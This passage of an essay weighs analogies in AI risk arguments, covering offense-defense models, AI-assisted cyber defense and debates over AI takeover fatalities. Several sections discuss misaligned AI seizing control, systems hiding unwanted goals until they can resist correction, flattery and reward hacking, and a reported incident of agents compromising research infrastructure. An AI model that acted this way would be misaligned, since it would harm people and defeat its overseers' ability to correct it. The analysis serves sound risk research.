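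Readers who replied to Barnett on the online forum where he published his objection mostly conceded that analogies are weak evidence but disputed his advice to avoid them. One said that most people need something concrete, and suggested giving one analogy, then a plausible rival, and explaining where AI lies between them. Another said that analogies quickly reveal where two people disagree.

One reader also denied that the baby chimpanzee was a selective choice, because the same conversation had considered the view that AI is a tool, like Google Maps. Barnett replied that most intelligent optimists do not think about AI this way, and that the speakers seemed to have raised the comparison only to caricature their opponents. Ajeya Cotra, the guest in that conversation, had rejected it because people wrote Google Maps line by line after deciding what it should do, and nobody produces AI systems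 that way. She was right that this difference removes a reason for calm, but an opponent could fairly ask her to apply the same scrutiny to the chimpanzee.

Another commenter proposed ranking analogies below models and below reference classes, which are sets of comparable past cases. On this view, analogies and reference classes differ by degree, depending on how easily an opponent can answer with a rival comparison. Kokotajlo's three conquests would fall somewhere in the middle. The three commanders came from one part of Europe within a generation, and he considered failures as well as successes, which is more than most people do with a precedent, but he had only three cases.

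Sceptics choose their comparisons too. Pinker says that fearing a takeover by clever machines is like fearing that jet planes, which fly better than eagles, will swoop down and seize our cattle. But jets have no goals, while companies now sell AI agents to pursue goals that users give them. This difference weakens Pinker's reassurance, though he would answer that the goals come from people.

If Barnett is right that a precedent gives us almost no evidence about AI, then AI's differences from it give us almost none either. A critic who accepts this can dismiss the conquistadors altogether, but cannot then count AI's lack of horses, armour or ambition as evidence that we are safe.

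## When is it a mistake to say that a difference makes things worse?

A difference that sounds alarming can leave a risk unchanged or even reduce it. People who worry about AI can miss this and treat every difference from a precedent as a further reason for alarm. They say, for example, that AI must be more dangerous than Cortés because it thinks faster and can run in thousands of copies. People often make this mistake because they imagine only what the attacker would do with such a feature.

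### When defenders have the feature too

An AI system that can find software flaws for a thief can also find them for the company that wrote the software. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could search their own software and open-source programs for flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared these firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed flaws as quickly as before. The share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month was 1.4% before the launch and fell by about two thirds.

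The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell, but the number they exploited did not change. If a firm discloses two and a half times as many flaws and attackers exploit as many as before, the share drops from 1.4% to below 0.6%. Mosk's figures are evidence against the reasonable worry that publishing so many flaws would show attackers where to strike, but they don't show that attacks became rarer. Attackers presumably had only weaker models during the study, so we also can't infer from it what happens when both sides have the best model.

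*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) has a simple model of AI speeding up attack and defence. If both speed up equally, flaws appear faster but defenders also deal with them faster, so the number still open stays the same on average. If only attackers use AI, that number rises substantially. An attacker's speed therefore matters mainly relative to the defender's. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), a small loss of the defenders' relative speed can do as much harm as a many-fold increase in the number of attacks. Defenders can also slow attackers down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions or by locking accounts after failed logins. Attackers who could move quickly often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

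None of this guarantees that attackers and defenders will benefit equally. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models organisations whose staff can't test and install repairs as fast as AI discovers new problems. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about organisations that lag behind in security, points out that an attacker who invests something will have the advantage over a defender who invests nothing. The imbalance may be worse in biology than in software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. A claim that AI's speed makes attacks more dangerous therefore has to specify the kind of attack and whether the defenders can keep up.

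### When more of the feature reverses its effect

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the balance between two sides in a conflict often changes when both double their forces, and that growth on both sides can help the attacker up to a point and the defender after that.

Their model of an invasion has a border with ten points where an attacker could strike. The defender doesn't know which ones the attacker will choose and spreads its army evenly. The attacker concentrates its army at as few points as possible, but only one unit of troops (say, 10,000 soldiers) can usefully fight at each point. Defenders have the advantage of cover, so each one costs the attacker two soldiers. If the armies are the same size, the model gives these results:

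| Size of each army | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

With small armies, the attacker can break through a thinly guarded stretch of border. Once the defender has enough troops to guard every stretch well, surprise no longer helps. Garfinkel and Dafoe apply this to the Normandy landings of 1944, in which the Allies misled the German army about where they would land, forcing it to spread out. The Germans could have guarded every plausible beach if both sides had had far more troops, while the Allies might not have been able to land a large enough force if both had had far fewer.

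The same pattern appears in a model of software flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each find x of them at random. The defender repairs the flaws it finds, so the attacker can use only the ones it found that the defender missed, which average x × (1 − x/100). If each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 usable flaws on average. That number rises to 25 if each finds 50, then falls to 9 if each finds 90 and to zero if both find all 100. Better AI tools for finding flaws could therefore make things worse for some years and then much better.

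Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, which is unrealistic for most software. Defenders benefit in the long run only if they find most of the flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. They also assume that each side finds flaws independently of the other. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender because it can repair whatever the attacker knows about. If both sides ran copies of the same model and it always found the same flaws, copyability would favour the defence, because the attacker would have nothing left to exploit.

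Growth doesn't always end up helping the defender. For missiles fired at a ship, the expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

where A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor destroys its target, and Q the chance that a surviving missile hits the ship. If P is 0.8 and Q is 0.5, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever fill the sky with interceptors, since these would get in one another's way. They think drones might be able to form such a wall, because drones can hover and coordinate, but they are far from certain of it. So "cheap AI-guided weapons favour the attacker" may be right about missiles at every scale and wrong about drones once there are enough of them.

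A growing advantage for attackers may not keep making things worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is much easier than attack. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because deterring an attack then requires large armies, and any war is a big one. If attackers have a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and less costly. If AI gave attackers a very large advantage, it could therefore make war more likely without leaving states worse off than they would be with a moderate advantage.

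### When the stronger side can afford mercy

A more powerful AI system has a better chance of taking control, but it doesn't follow that everyone is more certain to die. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers what would happen after a takeover by AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. If they expanded industry as fast as possible, they might heat the oceans or use up the living world for materials, which would kill people as a side effect. But he thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually reach, so they might do it even if they cared only very slightly about human survival.

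A weaker AI system might have to kill a great many people to win, or to stop them from taking power back. Alvarado's massacre in Tenochtitlan may have had a similar cause, since he was holding a hostile city with a small garrison. Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned systems took over, human extinction would be about 25% likely and about half of all people would die on average. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

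Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in effect answer him in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. You could easily keep a pile of forty-one stones in your house, but you don't. Most people never spare the sugar that would feed the nearest anthill either. An AI system able to harvest the energy of stars could easily spare the 800 gigawatts that eight billion human bodies need, but it would have to prefer this to every other use of that power.

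Both sides therefore agree that sparing people would take few of an AI system's resources, and they disagree about whether the system would care at all. Greenblatt puts the chance that it would have at least a small motive to spare people at roughly 85%. The motive might come from the system's own preferences, or from the prospect of a reward from others, such as aliens it later met. One reader who accepted the structure of his argument put the chance at no more than 10–15%. If the reader is right, it hardly matters that sparing people would take few resources.

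Delay could also matter more if several AI systems were racing to expand. One of them might lose much of its share by waiting a month, even though all of them together would lose almost nothing. A month's delay would also matter a lot to a system that valued the present far more than the future.

### When the difference breaks the comparison

It can be a mistake to say that a difference makes things worse when the difference removes whatever caused the precedent to turn out as it did. For example, AI training is compared with natural selection, which failed to make people try to have as many descendants as possible. Someone might add that AI developers will miss their target by even more, because they have months and evolution had millions of years.

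Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, give a reason to doubt that the difference between natural selection and AI training makes things worse. Natural selection can change only an organism's genes, which contain none of what it learns during its life. Developers train AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to improve its output, and so acts directly on the network that produces the behaviour. Barnett and his co-authors think human learning is a closer comparison. A child raised in a culture where everybody considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to agree.

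If evolution missed its target because it influenced behaviour so indirectly, developers having less time does not make the precedent more alarming, because AI training lacks that cause of failure. However, developers being able to adjust every number in a network doesn't mean they can choose its motives. They reward what a system does in training, and quite different motives can lead to the same behaviour there. Barnett and colleagues accept that present systems flatter their users and sometimes find ways to score well without doing the task. This evidence from AI itself is a better reason to worry about unintended goals than evolution is.

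A difference can also be so large that we can no longer learn anything from the precedent. Suppose historians in Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model had seen only wars in which both armies were size 1 or both were size 2. The number of attackers who got through rose from 0.8 in the smaller wars to 1.2 in the larger ones, so the historians would probably expect even more to get through if both armies were size 5, but none would.

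Forecasts are even harder when the change is in kind rather than in quantity. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, give the example of the naval race before the First World War. The first dreadnought was a new kind of battleship, and the dozens that Britain and Germany built afterwards added more of the same kind. The effects of a new kind of force are difficult to predict because both sides learn how to use it by trial and error. Before 1914, for example, most analysts failed to see how strongly machine guns and barbed wire favoured defenders.

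More copies of the AI agents that companies already use would be something like more dreadnoughts, and experience with present agents is a fair guide to them. An army without human soldiers would be new. AI may be unlike anything in history, but people who say so can't also claim that it is at least as likely to succeed as the conquistadors were, because that claim requires AI to have what made the conquistadors succeed, or something that has the same effect.

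### Adding up differences that disagree

Most precedents differ from AI in ways that both strengthen and weaken the case for risk, so someone has to weigh the differences. The numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates of any real danger. Suppose a precedent suggests a 20% chance that an attempt to seize power succeeds, which means odds of 1 to 4. AI's speed doubles the odds, and so does copyability. Dependence on power stations and chip factories that people run divides the odds by three. The new odds are

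1/4 × 2 × 2 ÷ 3 = 1/3

or 1 to 3, which is a 25% chance. If dependence divides the odds by five instead, they come out at 1 to 5, or about 17%. (Odds are convenient here because doubling a probability of 60% would give 120%.)

In both versions, two differences strengthen the conclusion and one weakens it, yet the chance goes up in one version and down in the other. Counting differences therefore can't show whether AI is more dangerous than the precedent. In this example, the chance goes up if dependence divides the odds by less than four and down if it divides them by more. Evidence about how long data centres could run without human staff would help to estimate that number, while adding a fourth or fifth advantage to AI's list might not.

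Longer lists also tend to include the same advantage twice. Speed and copyability both let an attacker think more before anyone responds, and for some jobs a thousand copies are much the same as one copy running a thousand times as fast. To avoid this, we can ask how much copyability adds for a system that is already fast. If it adds nothing, the odds double only once. Dependence then divides them by three, which leaves odds of 1 to 6, or about 14%. That is below the precedent's 20%, so counting the advantage twice had made the risk seem higher than the precedent's when it was lower.

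Features may also reinforce each other, as speed and copyability do when many copies attack at once, and then copyability might more than double the odds. Critics should be equally careful not to count overlapping obstacles as separate ones. For example, a supply of capable robots would remove most of the difficulty behind "AI has no hands", "AI can't build factories" and "AI needs technicians".

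### "Disanalogy on demand"

Some critics suspect that people worried about AI can always find a difference when they need one. The pseudonymous AgentMa (2026) called this "disanalogy on demand" in *But AI is Different*, a minor post published on the Effective Altruism Forum in May. AgentMa notes that Claude helped with it.

AgentMa's examples start from reassuring precedents. One argument is that people have kept coerced populations under control for thousands of years, so they can control AI. People worried about AI reply that superintelligent AI will be more capable than enslaved people were. Another argument is that no company is dismissing its programmers to buy computing power, which suggests that shortages of computing power will hold back any AI that tries to improve itself. The reply is that a smarter system will find a way around the shortage. AgentMa complains that people describe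 the future system so loosely that it can differ from any precedent in whatever way suits their argument, and that no evidence can then count against them. AgentMa thinks this is why well-informed people with the same facts can put the risk at anything from 1% to 50%.

The complaint is fairer to some of these replies than to others. One specific difference is that AI might plan better than the people guarding it, which clearly affects whether they can keep control. A critic can answer with another specific difference, since developers can inspect and retrain an AI system in ways that no slaveholder could. AgentMa also argues that if historians can't agree on what caused past events, nobody should trust armchair predictions about a system without precedent. If so, nobody should trust armchair predictions that all will be well either.

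Barnett and colleagues make the charge more forcefully, against Yudkowsky and Soares. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in the answer. They argue that a theory can't be tested if it makes predictions about superintelligence but none about the systems that come before it. Cars and aeroplanes became safe because engineers fixed one failure after another. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that superintelligent AI is different because nobody can fix a system once it is strong enough to resist correction, so people will get only one try.

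Barnett and his co-authors answer that AI systems will probably pass through many levels of power first. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate something like this with a story about dragons. If you tried to enslave young dragons, they would eventually grow up and kill you, however slowly they grew. Barnett and his co-authors object that nobody knows how dragons behave, because dragons don't exist.

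The story is a poor argument, but the claim behind it need not be. Someone who says that AI is different can answer the charge by naming the mechanism, saying whether it strengthens or weakens a particular conclusion, and describing a finding that would count against them. For the claim that we get only one try, the mechanism could be that a system with unwanted goals behaves well while people can still correct it. Cars and aeroplanes would then offer no reassurance. It would be evidence against this mechanism if faults appeared while systems were weak and, once corrected, did not return as the systems grew stronger.

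Barnett and his co-authors believe we already have such evidence, because OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They wrote this before OpenAI's agents compromised the company's research infrastructure in 2026. That incident counts somewhat against their view, although developers may be able to fix a fault they can see. Either way, the claim is now about something people can observe.

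Vivek S, a reader of AgentMa's post, made a similar reply about jobs. Electricity and television didn't automate all mental work, but he thinks this is weak evidence about AI, because it is much clearer how AI could.

Holden Karnofsky avoids this mistake in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*. He argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could still defeat humanity by quickly growing to rival it in population and resources. AI systems can be copied far faster than human workers can be raised and educated, which takes about twenty years. This difference therefore strengthens the conclusion that AI could overpower people, provided there are enough chips.

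Anyone can check that condition against Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-5, which was 7 million digital workers. Even the top of its range, 300 million, is far below the several billion people who work, so on those figures one company's systems could not rival humanity now. If the computing power available to them tripled every year, and each digital worker needed as much of it as today, 7 million would grow to about 3.5 billion in a little under six years. If that growth stalled, or if the copies could not get resources, the argument would be much weaker.

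The usual case for AI risk, which Grace sets out in order to criticise it, includes a step that does not meet the standard. This step holds that AI systems would have easier access to power and resources than people "because of the AI having far greater intelligence", but it doesn't explain how intelligence turns into power. If a critic points out that AI systems own no land and can't hold office, a defender can reply that they will be clever enough to get around that, and can say the same about any other obstacle. The defender could repair the step by choosing one route to power, such as making money in financial markets. People could then check whether more capable systems earn more when they trade against human professionals, and whether the systems or their owners keep the profits.
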